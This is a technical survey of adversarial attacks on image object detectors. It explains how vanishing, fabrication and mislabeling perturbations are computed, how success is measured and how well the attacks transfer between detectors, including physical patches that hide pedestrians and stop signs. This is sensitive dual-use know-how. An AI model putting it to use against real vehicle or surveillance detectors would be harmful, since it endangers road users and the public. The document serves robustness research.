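# Vanishing, fabrication, mislabeling and box-flooding attacks on object detectors, and which of them transfer

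## How object detectors work and how attack transfer is tested

An object detector takes a photograph or video frame and returns a list of rectangles around the objects it finds, each with a class label such as "person" or "car" and a confidence score. Automated vehicles and surveillance cameras run detectors on live video, and other software acts on their output.

An adversarial attack on a detector is a deliberate change to the image, often too faint for a person to notice, that disrupts the detector's list of objects. The detector may miss an object, report one that is not there, give an object the wrong name, or produce so many boxes that the list arrives late. Attackers often compute the change on a detector they own and hope it also works on one they cannot inspect. Researchers disagree about which of these errors transfer to the second detector.

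### From an image to a list of boxes

Given a street photograph with a pedestrian, a car and a stop sign, an object detector first uses a neural network called the backbone to turn the pixels into a coarse grid of numerical features. From those features it computes candidate boxes, usually far more than there are objects. *Understanding Object Detection Through An Adversarial Lens* (Chow, Liu and colleagues, 2020) represents each candidate as four numbers for its position and size, an objectness score between 0 and 1, and a probability for each class. Objectness is the detector's estimate of how likely the box is to contain an object of any kind. Some detectors have no separate objectness score and use the class confidence instead (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024, *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks in Object Detection*).

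Most candidate boxes lie on road, wall or sky, and a confidence threshold removes them. Suppose a candidate box on a pedestrian has an objectness of 0.90 and a "person" probability of 0.95. Many detectors multiply the two, which gives a score of 0.855. The box stays if the threshold is 0.70, the default for one of the detectors that Chow and colleagues attacked. To remove it, an attacker only has to lower the score to just below 0.70.

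Several boxes usually remain around the same pedestrian, and non-maximum suppression (NMS) removes the duplicates. It keeps the highest-scoring box of a class, deletes every other box of that class that overlaps it by more than a set limit, and repeats with the next highest-scoring box left until every box has been kept or deleted. Intersection over union (IoU) measures overlap as the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Two boxes 50 pixels wide and 100 tall, one shifted 10 pixels sideways from the other, share 4,000 pixels and cover 6,000, so their IoU is 0.67. NMS would delete the lower-scoring box at a limit of 0.5 but keep both at 0.7. After NMS, the street scene has three boxes, one per object.

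### Three detector designs

Two-stage detectors first propose regions that might contain an object and then classify each region. The standard example is *Faster R-CNN* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2015). On a 1000 by 600 pixel image, it starts from about 20,000 reference boxes of preset shapes, and NMS with an overlap limit of 0.7 cuts the resulting proposals to about 2,000. The second stage labels and adjusts the best of these, and another round of NMS removes duplicate detections.

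One-stage detectors skip the proposals and predict boxes and labels in a single pass. *You Only Look Once* (Redmon, Divvala and colleagues, 2015) introduced the first detector in the YOLO family, which divides the image into a 7 by 7 grid and predicts two boxes per cell, 98 in all. With so few boxes, NMS added only 2 to 3 points of accuracy. SSD, another one-stage detector, produces 8,732 boxes per image in its standard form, according to *Convolutional Neural Networks for Aerial Multi-Label Pedestrian Detection* (2018), and relies on NMS to thin them out.

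Transformer detectors predict the final set of objects directly. *End-to-End Object Detection with Transformers* (Carion, Massa and colleagues, 2020) introduced DETR, the first prominent one. DETR has 100 output slots, each of which yields either one object or "no object". Training matches every real object to exactly one slot and counts duplicates as errors, so the network learns not to produce them. Carion and colleagues checked this by adding NMS. It improved the predictions of the first decoder layer, where one slot's prediction cannot yet depend on the others, but slightly worsened those of the last layer, where it deleted correct boxes.

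Faster R-CNN and SSD need NMS, but DETR does not. Some recent YOLO versions don't need it either. *YOLO26* (2026), an analysis of one such version, lists YOLOv10 and YOLO26 as NMS-free, though some versions released between them, such as YOLOv13, still depend on it. An attack that works by overloading NMS cannot work that way on a detector that doesn't use it.

### Perturbation, budget, surrogate and victim

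In the most common kind of attack, the attacker adds a perturbation δ to the image x, giving x′ = x + δ, and accepts a limit ε on how far any pixel may change:

max |δ| ≤ ε

The perturbation budget limits how much an attack can change each colour value in an image. Colour values run from 0 to 255, so a budget of 8/255 lets each value move by at most 8 steps. Chow and colleagues used a budget of about that size, and Nguyen and colleagues call 10/255 typical. In a patch attack, the attacker can instead change a small area in any way, for instance with a printed sticker, but leaves the rest of the image alone.

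The attacker finds δ by adapting the method used to train detectors. In training, a loss function measures how far the detector's output is from a desired output, and its gradient gives the direction in which to adjust the network's weights. The attacker keeps the weights fixed and takes the gradient with respect to the pixels instead. At each step, the attacker changes every pixel slightly in the direction that brings the detector's output closer to the wanted error, then trims any change that exceeds the budget. Chow and colleagues took 10 steps per image. The attacker chooses the loss according to the error they want.

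Computing this gradient requires the detector's weights. The detector that supplies the gradients is the surrogate, and the detector the attacker tries the finished image on is the victim. These are the same model in a white-box attack and different models in a transfer attack, where the attacker gets no feedback from the victim. Papers often use "black-box" both for transfer attacks and for attacks that query the victim and adjust to its outputs, although querying gives the attacker much more information.

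### Four attacks on one street scene

On the clean photograph the detector reports a person, a car and a stop sign.

| Attack | What the detector reports |
|---|---|
| Vanishing | Nothing at all, or the car and the stop sign without the pedestrian |
| Fabrication | Objects on empty road and sky, with or without the three real ones |
| Targeted mislabeling | Three boxes in the right places, but the stop sign now has the label "umbrella" |
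| Box flooding | A list that arrives late, because thousands of candidates passed the threshold and went into NMS |

Chow and colleagues grouped vanishing, fabrication and mislabeling attacks into one family, called TOG. TOG also has an untargeted version that only pushes the detector away from the correct answer. The results of this version vary by image. On one detector, it produced false objects in three of four test photographs and made the detector report no objects in the fourth.

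### What mean average precision hides

The usual score for a detector is mean average precision (mAP). A detection counts as correct if it has the right label and its IoU with the true box reaches a threshold, often 0.5. For each class, the evaluator ranks all detections by confidence and works down the list, recording precision (the share of detections so far that are correct) as recall (the share of real objects found) rises. Averaging precision over a set of recall levels gives the class's average precision, and the mean over classes is mAP. Some papers also average over several IoU thresholds, which gives lower scores for the same detector.

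A missed pedestrian lowers recall, and a phantom car lowers precision. A stop sign labeled "umbrella" lowers both, because the evaluator counts one missing stop sign and one false umbrella. These errors are combined into a single score, which doesn't show which kind occurred. For example, Chow and colleagues ran white-box attacks on YOLOv3, which scored 83.4 on the PASCAL VOC benchmark before any attack. Vanishing attacks, which remove detections, and fabrication attacks, which add false ones, both lowered the score to 0.3. Mislabeling attacks lowered it to about 3.

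Average precision can also understate an attack. Phantom boxes that rank below every correct detection of their class barely affect it, but any of them above the confidence threshold still reach the downstream software. Nguyen and colleagues warn that some attacks cause only small falls in mAP because they were not designed to lower it. The alternative is an attack success rate, the share of attempts that meet a stated rule. That rule differs from paper to paper, so Nguyen and colleagues left such rates out of their comparison.

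### Testing transfer

A transfer test crosses surrogates with victims. The experimenter computes perturbations on each detector in turn and runs all the others on the resulting images. Chow and colleagues did this with the untargeted TOG attack on PASCAL VOC. Part of their result, in mAP, looks like this:

| Surrogate | Victim: YOLOv3 | Victim: SSD300 | Victim: SSD512 | Victim: Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
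| No attack | 83.4 | 76.1 | 79.8 | 67.4 |
| YOLOv3 | 0.6 | 72.7 | 73.9 | 55.6 |
| SSD300 | 56.9 | 0.9 | 38.8 | 50.4 |
| SSD512 | 56.2 | 58.0 | 0.7 | 36.0 |
| Faster R-CNN | 79.5 | 75.8 | 78.1 | 2.6 |

The diagonal holds the white-box attacks, which nearly always look very damaging. Off the diagonal, the damage is smaller and depends on the direction of transfer. Perturbations computed on SSD512 cut Faster R-CNN's score almost in half, while those computed on Faster R-CNN barely lower SSD512's. *AdvSerial* (2026), a study of patches against pedestrian detectors, found a similar asymmetry with newer models. Patches computed on a DETR variant succeeded about 74% of the time on YOLO detectors, compared with 16% to 62% in the other direction.

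Why two detectors share a weakness is less settled. Faster R-CNN and both SSD models in the table use the same type of backbone, and Chow and colleagues concluded that a common backbone does not guarantee transfer. Chen, Monteuuis and Petit (2026), in *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, treat the backbone as more important. On driving images, their attack on a Faster R-CNN lowered the score of a RetinaNet (a one-stage detector) with the same backbone from 28.7 to 2.2. The score of a second Faster R-CNN with a different backbone fell only from 31.8 to 17.0. But they used a budget of 16/255 and 40 steps, about twice the budget and four times the steps of the earlier test, and that alone could make a perturbation transfer better.

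The perturbation budget strongly affects transfer. Chen and colleagues varied it for the same surrogate and measured the score of Mask R-CNN, a related model that also outlines each object's pixels. The score fell from 19.8 on clean images to 17.0 at a budget of 2/255, 6.2 at 8/255 and 1.5 at 16/255. A larger budget also degrades the image as ordinary noise would, so a careful test includes random noise of the same size as a control, as Nguyen and colleagues did in a trial on 26 detectors.

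Even the code used to implement an attack can affect the results. On the COCO benchmark, Chow and colleagues' fabrication attack cut YOLOv3's score from 54.2 to 1.5. Nguyen and colleagues rewrote the attack for another software library and, with ten steps and a slightly larger budget, cut the same type of detector's score only from 52.8 to 38.3. It is therefore much safer to compare results within one paper than across papers.

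### Any error or the intended error

An attack transfers in the loose sense if a perturbation computed on the surrogate causes any error on the victim. It transfers in the strict sense, called same-effect transfer, only if the victim makes the error the attacker intended. For example, if a perturbation makes the surrogate label a stop sign as an umbrella but makes the victim miss the sign entirely, the attack has transferred only in the loose sense. Much of the dispute over which attack goal transfers best depends on which sense each paper counts, and mAP can measure only the loose one.

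An attack can cause errors on a second detector without causing the error it was designed to cause. Chow and colleagues illustrate this with a photograph of a person and a bicycle, using SSD300 as the surrogate. The vanishing attack transferred fully to SSD512, which detected nothing. The fabrication attack also transferred, but produced fewer phantom objects. A mislabeling attack meant to turn both objects into buses made SSD512 report extra objects instead, and another, aimed at more plausible labels, had no effect on it. On a small version of YOLOv3, the vanishing attack caused errors but did not make the objects disappear. These results come from one photograph, so they are little evidence of how often such mismatches occur.

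Chen and colleagues tested transfer on a larger scale, using 1,000 driving images. Their perturbations transferred easily from Faster R-CNN to Mask R-CNN, but the two models then disagreed about the number, size and labels of the objects. For instance, Faster R-CNN produced many more false riders and motorcycles. The disagreement was consistent enough that a defense comparing the two outputs separated attacked images from clean ones almost perfectly. Because the attack was untargeted, there was no intended error for the second model to reproduce, so the result cannot show that a chosen error would have failed to transfer. It does show that mAP can collapse for both models while they make quite different mistakes.

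They also tried to make a detector and a segmentation model agree under attack. With full access to both models, they optimized one perturbation to fool both and added a term that rewarded similar outputs. The models' agreement score was 0.91 on clean images, where 1 means that every detection matches in location and label. The score fell to 0.34 under the attack without the extra term and to 0.52 with it. A transfer attacker cannot optimize for agreement in this way without access to the victim's gradients.

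## How vanishing, fabrication and mislabeling attacks are computed

The TOG attacks of Chow and colleagues are convenient for comparing how attackers compute each kind of error, because the vanishing, fabrication and mislabeling versions share the same update rule, perturbation budget and number of steps. They differ only in the list of detections that the attacker puts into the loss and in whether each step lowers or raises that loss.

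Earlier attacks gave the attacker less control over which errors the detector made. *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2017) describes DAG, which assigns a random wrong label to each region that a two-stage detector proposes and shifts the region's score towards that label. Because the perturbed image can produce new proposals that the detector still labels correctly, Xie and colleagues loosened NMS to include about 3,000 proposals per image in the attack instead of 300. RAP, from *Robust Adversarial Perturbation on Deep Proposal-based Models* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2018), lowers the confidence of good proposals and drives their positions and sizes towards very large offsets. UEA, from *Transferable Adversarial Attacks for Image and Video Object Detection* (Wei, Liang and colleagues, 2018), trains a separate network to produce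 the perturbations, which cut the time per image on Faster R-CNN to 0.17 seconds, compared with about 4 for RAP and 8 for DAG. All three rely on region proposals, so an attacker cannot compute them on YOLO or SSD, and Chow and colleagues class all three as untargeted.

### The loss and the update rule

A detector's training loss has three terms:

L = L_obj + L_box + L_class

*Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness and Adversarial Training Strategies for Object Detection* (Winter, Martini and colleagues, 2026) describes the same split as typical of modern detectors. The first term concerns objectness, written C below. *TOG* (Chow, Liu and colleagues, 2020) gives the terms for YOLOv3. A candidate box that belongs to a real object adds −log C to L_obj, and every other candidate adds −log(1 − C). For example, a candidate on the pedestrian with an objectness of 0.90 adds 0.11, and one on bare road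 with an objectness of 0.05 adds 0.05. If the training data listed no pedestrian there, the first candidate would add 2.30 instead.

L_box is the squared error in a box's position and size. L_class compares the predicted class probabilities with the true label. Both include only the candidates that belong to an object.

At each step, TOG updates the attacked image x′ as follows:

x′ ← clip[ x′ − α · sign(∇L(x′, O*)) ]

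Here O* is the list of detections the attacker substitutes for the true one, ∇L is the gradient with respect to the pixels, and α is the step size. The sign function discards the size of each gradient component, so each colour value moves by a full step however little it affects the loss. The clip keeps the perturbation within the budget ε.

On a colour scale from 0 to 1, the group limited the change in each colour value to ε = 0.031 (roughly 8/255) and used 10 steps of size α = 0.008 (roughly 2/255). A value that moves the same way every time reaches the limit at the fourth step. The remaining six steps let the attack reverse values that were moving the wrong way. The vanishing attack on YOLOv3 altered about 98% of the pixels.

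### Erasing and inventing objects with the same loss

For a vanishing attack, the attacker sets O* to an empty list, written ∅. No candidate now belongs to an object, so L_box and L_class have nothing to add up, and every candidate contributes −log(1 − C). The attacker lowers that sum:

x′ ← clip[ x′ − α · sign(∇L_obj(x′, ∅)) ]

A detector first computes objectness as an unbounded number, the logit, and then maps it into the range from 0 to 1. For an objectness of C, the logit is log(C / (1 − C)), so an objectness of 0.5 corresponds to a logit of 0 and one of 0.9 to a logit of 2.2. The slope of −log(1 − C) with respect to the logit is C, so the pedestrian's candidate initially has 18 times as much weight in the gradient as the patch of road. The vanishing attack therefore concentrates on the boxes that the detector was going to report, and each box loses weight as its objectness falls.

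A fabrication attack uses the same loss with the opposite sign:

x′ ← clip[ x′ + α · sign(∇L_obj(x′, ∅)) ]

Each step now raises objectness wherever it can. The slope is still C, so a background box gains weight as its objectness rises, and boxes that already looked slightly like objects start with more weight. The loss doesn't specify a phantom object's position, size or class, so its label comes from the detector's own class probabilities. The loss also doesn't remove real objects, because it raises their objectness too.

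The name "TOG-fabrication" covers two different attacks. In the earlier report, Chow and colleagues raised the full loss at the detector's original detections, which lowers the scores of real objects and raises those of the background. The later paper uses the same update for its untargeted attack. The earlier version of fabrication left an mAP of 1.41 on YOLOv3 and 7.34 on SSD300, while the later version left 0.25 and 0.57. Other changes may account for part of the gap, since SSD300's score on clean images also differs between the two papers.

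The formula for the vanishing attack differs from the one in the earlier report, but the attack itself is the same. The earlier version lowered the full loss towards an empty scene. With no objects in the scene, that loss is just the objectness term times a constant, which the sign function discards.

An attacker can also compute a single vanishing perturbation to use on every image. Chow and colleagues trained one on 12,800 images over 50 passes. It cut YOLOv3's mAP from 83.43 to 14.16 and SSD512's from 79.83 to 46.17. Perturbations fitted to each image cut mAP much more. For a smaller YOLOv3, training took 8 hours and applying the result took about a millisecond. Chow and colleagues call this a black-box attack because it needs no gradients when it is applied, but training used the victim's gradients, so it is not a transfer attack in the sense that matters here.

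### Putting new labels on the old boxes

For targeted mislabeling, the attacker copies the detector's own output, replaces the labels, and lowers the full loss towards the edited list:

x′ ← clip[ x′ − α · sign(∇[L_obj + L_box + L_class](x′, O*)) ]

The boxes in O* are the ones the detector already reports, so L_obj and L_box start out small. If the perturbation begins to erase or move a box, these terms grow and counteract the change. The class term changes the label. YOLOv3 predicts an independent probability for each class, so this term has to lower the true label's probability as well as raise the chosen label's.

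The attacker can choose any label, but the group used two rules to test the attack systematically. The most-likely target is the wrong label that the detector already gives the highest probability, and the least-likely target is the label with the lowest probability. In the transfer test's photograph of a person and a bicycle, the most-likely labels were dog and horse, and the least-likely label was bus for both objects. SSD300 still reported both buses with at least 95% confidence.

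### Detectors without an objectness score

DETR and its relatives have no objectness term for an attacker to lower. *Corrupting Attention* (2026) notes that attacks on convolutional detectors targeted proposals, preset reference boxes or objectness scores, none of which transformer detectors expose. An attacker can still optimize for an output with no detected objects. Yahn, Tekin and colleagues (2025) did this in *Adversarial Attention Perturbations for Large Object Detection Transformers* with an attack called AFOG, which uses only box and class losses.

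AFOG's vanishing attack lowers the detector's losses with an empty list of detections as the target. For fabrication, AFOG takes the detector's output on the clean image without the usual confidence cut-off of 0.5, which leaves many weak and mostly wrong detections. It sets each of their scores to 1.0 and lowers the loss with this list as the target. AFOG therefore strengthens particular false detections that the detector had already weakly made, whereas TOG raises objectness indiscriminately. AFOG also learns a map of which pixels matter most and scales the perturbation accordingly.

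### Three success rates with different rules

Chow and colleagues define a separate attack success rate for each goal. In words, the formulas are:

| Goal | Counted as a success | Divided by |
|---|---|---|
| Vanishing | Each object from the clean image that no box in the attacked image overlaps by at least the IoU threshold | All objects detected in the clean images |
| Fabrication | Each image with more detections after the attack than before | All images |
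| Targeted mislabeling | Each object from the clean image that a box in the attacked image overlaps by at least the IoU threshold, with the chosen label | All objects detected in the clean images |

The vanishing and mislabeling rates are percentages of objects, while the fabrication rate is a percentage of images. A fabrication attack fully succeeds on an image if it adds one box anywhere, even a second box around a real car. A mislabeling attack has to keep each box in place and change its label to a particular one of 20 or 80 classes. Comparing a fabrication rate of 90% with a mislabeling rate of 60% is therefore a poor way to judge which goal is easier to reach.

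The fabrication rule can also be too strict. Suppose a detector finds a person, a car and a stop sign in the clean image. After the attack, it reports the car, an "umbrella" where the stop sign is, and a phantom truck. The vanishing rate is one third because only the person has no box; the stop sign still has one, and this rule counts a box whatever its label. If the attacker wanted all three objects labeled "umbrella", the mislabeling rate is also one third. The fabrication rate is zero despite the truck, because the detector reported three objects both before and after the attack. A second phantom truck would raise the fabrication rate to 100% without changing the other two rates.

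Other papers measure success differently. Xu, Wang and Lu (2026), in *Can Attack Difficulty Be Characterized Before Optimization?*, ran TOG's vanishing attack against YOLOv8 and counted an image as a success if at least one pedestrian disappeared. If one of five pedestrians disappears, the attack is a complete success under their rule but has a 20% success rate under Chow and colleagues' rule. Winter and colleagues cite a mislabeling paper that accepts an overlap of only 0.3, and they note that fabrication papers often report false detections as a share of all detections.

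### White-box results

The collapse in mAP that Chow and colleagues measured on YOLOv3 recurred on their other detectors. These are the scores on PASCAL VOC:

| Detector | No attack | Vanishing | Fabrication | Most-likely label | Least-likely label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 83.43 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 3.15 | 2.80 |
| SSD300 | 76.11 | 5.54 | 0.57 | 2.53 | 1.44 |
| SSD512 | 79.83 | 6.23 | 0.50 | 2.53 | 1.20 |
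| Faster R-CNN | 67.37 | 0.14 | 1.24 | 2.14 | 1.44 |

These detectors are now outdated, but the results are still a useful baseline. The ranking of the attack goals varies by detector. Vanishing left the lowest score on Faster R-CNN but the highest on both SSD models. The attacks also took about the same time to compute. On YOLOv3, vanishing took roughly 0.8 seconds per image and the others took just under a second.

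The attacks also caused the intended kinds of error. Chow and colleagues counted the boxes that three of the detectors produced at a range of confidence thresholds. Vanishing attacks sharply reduced the number of boxes at every threshold, fabrication attacks multiplied it, and mislabeling attacks left it almost unchanged.

When mislabeling attacks used least-likely targets, nearly all objects received a wrong label, but fewer than 80% received the chosen one. Attacks with most-likely targets produced the chosen label more often. Least-likely attacks still left a lower mAP on every detector in the table, so choosing an attack by mAP alone would favor the one that produced its chosen label less often.

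Yahn and colleagues have since used AFOG to repeat the white-box result on 12 newer transformer detectors, again with a budget of 0.031 and 10 steps. The detectors scored between 42.1 and 62.9 mAP on clean COCO images, between 0.9 and 5.1 under the vanishing attack, and between 1.4 and 11.3 under fabrication. Vanishing lowered mAP more on 11 of the 12. That is weak evidence that vanishing is easier, because mAP can understate the effect of fabrication. AFOG has no mislabeling version to compare.

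An attacker with full access can therefore achieve all of these goals, usually within ten small steps. Differences between the goals appear when the attack is transferred to a victim model, where only part of its effect on the surrogate carries over.

### How far each score has to move

This example, with invented numbers, shows why a partial effect might favour one goal over another. Suppose the confidence threshold is 0.5, and a detector gives a pedestrian an objectness of 0.9 and a "person" probability of 0.8, which multiply to a score of 0.72.

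To erase the pedestrian, the attacker has to lower objectness below 0.625, since 0.625 × 0.8 = 0.5. The objectness logit therefore has to fall by about 1.7, from 2.20 to 0.51.

To fabricate an object, the attacker starts from a background box with an objectness of 0.05 and a class probability of 0.8. The objectness has to rise above the same 0.625, so its logit has to increase from −2.94 to just over 0.51. That is a shift of about 3.5, twice as large.

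To mislabel the pedestrian, the attacker holds objectness at 0.9 and raises the probability of a wrong label from 0.02 to just over 0.556, so that the label's score passes 0.5 (0.556 × 0.9 = 0.5). This takes a logit shift of at least about 4.1. In a detector like YOLOv3, where class probabilities are independent, "person" would still have a probability of 0.8 and outrank the new label, so the attack would also have to lower the "person" logit by at least 1.2.

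Now suppose that the attacker achieves a shift of 6 on the surrogate, comfortably enough for any of the three goals, and that 40% of it survives on the victim. The surviving shift is 2.4:

| Goal | Shift needed | Score on the victim after a shift of 2.4 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erase the pedestrian | 1.7 | 0.36, below the threshold | Succeeds |
| Invent an object | 3.5 | 0.29, still below the threshold | Fails |
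| Rename the pedestrian | 4.1 | 0.17 for the wrong label, still below the threshold | Fails |

Only the erasure works. Erasing the pedestrian requires 28% of the surrogate's shift to survive transfer, while adding a false object requires 58% and changing a label requires 69%.

Xu and colleagues use a similar measure, the vanishing margin, which is the logarithm of a box's score minus the logarithm of the threshold. On that scale the pedestrian is 0.36 above the threshold, the background box 2.5 below it and the wrong label 3.3 below it, the same order as in the logit example. But they also account for how steeply the score responds to the pixels, which the logit example ignores. A large gap can be easier to close than a small one if the score responds more steeply.

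Experiments by Xu and colleagues suggest that distance and slope together explain much of the variation in how many steps an attack needs. From the clean image alone, they estimated how much the pixels would have to change before a pedestrian vanished, then compared this estimate with the number of steps an attack took. For a plain gradient attack on driving images, the rank correlation was 0.975 (1 is perfect agreement), but for TOG's vanishing attack it was only 0.607. They attribute the difference to TOG acting on many candidate boxes at once, which then interact through the threshold and NMS. These were white-box attacks with a single goal, so the results support measuring a distance to the threshold but do not test the comparison between goals.

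The ranking in the example also depends on its starting values and threshold. Erasing a detection with objectness and class probability both at 0.99 takes a shift of about 4.6, more than it took to create the invented object. If the wrong label is the detector's second guess and starts at 0.15 instead of 0.02, the required shift is only 2.0. A surviving shift of 2.4 would then be enough to relabel the pedestrian if "person" fell by a similar amount. With a threshold of 0.7 instead of 0.5, erasing the original pedestrian takes a shift of 0.3, while creating the invented object takes 4.9.

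More basically, the example follows only one background box, but a fabrication attack can use any of thousands. If 40% of the shift remains on most of SSD's 8,732 candidate boxes but 60% remains on one in a thousand, about nine boxes get a shift of 3.6 and cross the threshold. One such box is enough for the attack to succeed under Chow and colleagues' formula, as long as no real object disappears at the same time.

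An erasure attack, by contrast, must push every candidate box on the pedestrian below the threshold. Xu and colleagues point out that suppressing one box can let an overlapping one through, because NMS would have used the stronger box to delete the weaker one. If ten candidates cover the pedestrian and each independently has a 90% chance of falling below the threshold, all ten fall only 35% of the time. Real candidates on one object share most of their pixels and features, so they probably fall together more often than that.

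The thousands of spare boxes also differ in how useful they are. An objectness of 0.05 is high for a patch of empty sky. A box that starts at 0.001 requires a shift of 7.4, which is more than the attacker achieved even on the surrogate. So the objection holds only if enough background boxes start close to the threshold and the surviving shift varies enough between boxes to push a few of them over it.

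## The case that vanishing attacks transfer best

In the worked example, erasing the pedestrian required the smallest share of the surrogate's shift to carry over to the victim. The general argument for vanishing attacks doesn't depend on those numbers. A detector reports an object only if a candidate box scores above the threshold. To make a real object vanish, an attacker only has to damage the features that keep its score up, regardless of what they come to resemble.

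Suppose one detector recognizes dogs mainly by fur and another mainly by the muzzle. A perturbation that gives a pedestrian's coat a furry texture might make the first detector report a dog, but not the second, because there is no muzzle. But the fur also covers up the coat, so if both detectors rely on clothing to recognize people, both "person" scores fall and both detectors lose the pedestrian.

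Detectors plausibly rely on many of the same features, since many are trained on the same photo collections and many start from a backbone pretrained to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a large labeled dataset. Ordinary bad conditions also commonly cause detectors to miss objects. In the simulated street scenes of *AdvSerial*, the failure rate for pedestrians without any adversarial pattern rose from 5.6% on a sunny day to 26.4% in fog and 30.6% at night.

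Erasing an object still means suppressing every candidate box on it. In *Making an Invisibility Cloak*, Wu, Lim and colleagues (2019) put the number of boxes overlapping an object in the hundreds or thousands, and they consider erasing it much harder than fooling an image classifier. That comparison is fair, but it doesn't show that mislabeling is easier than erasing, because a convincing mislabeling attack has to remove the old label from all the same boxes and then add a new one.

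### Patches that suppress every candidate box

Wu and colleagues trained patches on 10,000 COCO photographs of people. At each step they pasted the patch onto every person, with random changes in brightness, contrast, rotation and position, and adjusted its pixels to lower this loss:

L_obj = Σ max(Sᵢ + 1, 0)²

Sᵢ is the raw score of candidate box i, and a positive score means a detection. A box with a score of 2 adds 9 to the loss, a box at 0 adds 1, and a box at −1 or below adds nothing. Wu and colleagues chose this form so that the patch's capacity would go toward suppressing boxes that could still produce a detection, rather than boxes that were already harmless. The margin should also help transfer, since a box that scores −1 on the surrogate can score slightly higher on the victim without being detected.

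They tested each patch on YOLOv2, YOLOv3 and two versions of Faster R-CNN. The two versions have the same backbone, but C4 proposes regions from features at one resolution and FPN from features at several. These are some of the average precision scores for the "person" class:

| Patch | Victim: Faster R-CNN (C4) | Victim: Faster R-CNN (FPN) | Victim: YOLOv2 | Victim: YOLOv3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
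| None | 78.7 | 82.2 | 63.6 | 81.6 |
| Plain grey | 45.9 | 50.0 | 48.0 | 65.6 |
| From Faster R-CNN (C4) | 24.5 | 31.4 | 37.9 | 57.6 |
| From Faster R-CNN (FPN) | 20.9 | 23.5 | 22.6 | 40.2 |
| From YOLOv2 | 21.1 | 21.5 | 10.7 | 18.1 |
| From YOLOv3 | 28.3 | 31.5 | 20.0 | 17.8 |

The YOLOv2 patch is the best evidence here for the threshold argument. It lowered both Faster R-CNN scores further than the white-box patches trained on those detectors did. On YOLOv3, it came within 0.3 points of the white-box patch.

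The plain grey patch measures how much of the drop comes from covering people up. The YOLOv2 patch lowered the C4 detector's score by 57.6 points, and grey alone lowered it by 32.8. The adversarial pattern contributed much less in the opposite direction, where the C4 patch lowered YOLOv3's score by 24 points and grey accounted for 16 of them.

Training on several detectors, a common way to improve transfer, had mixed results. A patch trained on both YOLOv2 and Faster R-CNN left YOLOv3 at 39.0, far worse for the attacker than the 18.1 from a patch trained on YOLOv2 alone. But when Wu and colleagues used photographs from PASCAL VOC and INRIA, a pedestrian dataset, the multi-detector patches were the most effective.

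If almost any damage to shared features is enough, a patch trained to hide one kind of object should hide others too. Wu and colleagues' results support this only partly. Their "person" patch lowered average precision more than a plain grey patch did on all 20 PASCAL VOC classes, which they suggest is because people appear alongside most other objects in the training photographs. A "bus" patch beat grey on only 13 classes and a "horse" patch on 10. The horse patch was worse than grey even at hiding horses, with an average precision of 27.9 against 22.7 for grey.

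Another control counts against the strong form of the argument. Wu and colleagues printed the YOLOv2 patch as a poster and photographed people holding it upright and upside down. The inverted poster performed poorly even though it covers the same area with the same colours, so the pattern must exploit something more specific than a general weakness to clutter.

Printed patches also transferred less well than digital ones. The YOLOv2 poster fooled FCOS, which has a different design and was not used in training, but only slightly affected the FPN version of Faster R-CNN. On sweatshirts, the YOLOv2 pattern hid the wearer from YOLOv2 in about half the photographs and did not transfer well to other detectors, including FCOS.

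### A stop sign filmed indoors and outdoors

In an earlier experiment, described in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018) computed a physical disappearance attack on YOLOv2 and then tested it on a second detector. YOLOv2 produces 1,805 candidate boxes in their setup. Their loss was the highest "stop sign" probability in any of those boxes, so each step lowered that probability in whichever box currently had the highest. They moved and rotated the sign at random during training so that the pattern would work from different viewpoints.

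They tried a poster covering the whole sign and a pair of rectangular stickers. They then filmed each from 30 feet away until the sign left the picture, and ran the same videos through YOLOv2 and Faster R-CNN. These are the shares of frames in which the detector reported no stop sign:

| Attack | YOLOv2 (surrogate) | Faster R-CNN (victim) |
|---|---|---|
| Poster, indoors | 85.6% | 85.9% |
| Stickers, indoors | 85.0% | 58.9% |
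| Poster, outdoors | 72.5% | 40.2% |
| Stickers, outdoors | 63.5% | 18.9% |

The indoor poster transferred with no loss, but this supports the threshold argument less strongly than it would if the detectors had similar thresholds. Eykholt and colleagues kept YOLOv2 boxes that scored above 0.1, while their version of Faster R-CNN had a default threshold of 0.8. A sign whose score drops to 0.7 disappears at the higher threshold but stays well above the lower one. The results also include no miss rate for an ordinary sign filmed in the same way, so the detector may have missed the sign in some of these frames even without the attack.

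Both problems make transfer look easier than it was, yet even with a threshold of 0.8, the outdoor stickers made Faster R-CNN miss the sign in fewer than one frame in five. The success rule also counts frames where the detector draws a box around the sign but labels it as something else. The group also made stickers that YOLOv2 detected as stop signs, but they did not report a transfer test for those, so the experiment doesn't show whether vanishing or fabrication transfers better.

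### Pedestrian patches in 2026

Recent patches can transfer very well between related detectors. *AdvSerial*, from July 2026, optimizes a texture that covers about 85% of a person's body. Textures computed on YOLOv5 succeeded 87% of the time on YOLOv2, while textures computed on Deformable DETR succeeded about 74% of the time on YOLO detectors. But textures computed on YOLO detectors succeeded only 4% to 30% of the time on Faster R-CNN. The bottom of that range amounts to no transfer, because a plain white pattern scored about 5.5% on Faster R-CNN in a separate comparison in the paper.

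Wu and colleagues found good transfer from YOLO to Faster R-CNN, but *AdvSerial* reports inconsistent results in this direction. In its comparison with rival patches, a YOLOv2 texture has a 79% success rate on Faster R-CNN, far above the 4% to 30% in the paper's transfer matrix. The paper does not explain the difference, and until someone does, neither number can safely support a claim about this kind of transfer.

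The comparison still helps show whether people really disappear. The YOLOv2 texture succeeded 79.2% of the time on Faster R-CNN with a required overlap of 0.5, and 76.6% with a required overlap of 0.1. If the attack had only shifted the boxes, the looser rule would have counted most of them as detections again. The "person" detections were therefore mostly gone, though some may have survived under another label. *AdvSerial* also counted a wrong label as a success in its physical tests.

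Newer YOLO versions are harder to fool. Against textures from YOLOv2, the smallest versions of three newer detectors still found this share of the pedestrians:

| Victim | *AdvSerial* | Six rival patches |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8 | 63.8% | 92% to 98% |
| YOLOv10 | 67.1% | 93% to 98% |
| YOLOv12 | 92.4% | 95% to 98% |

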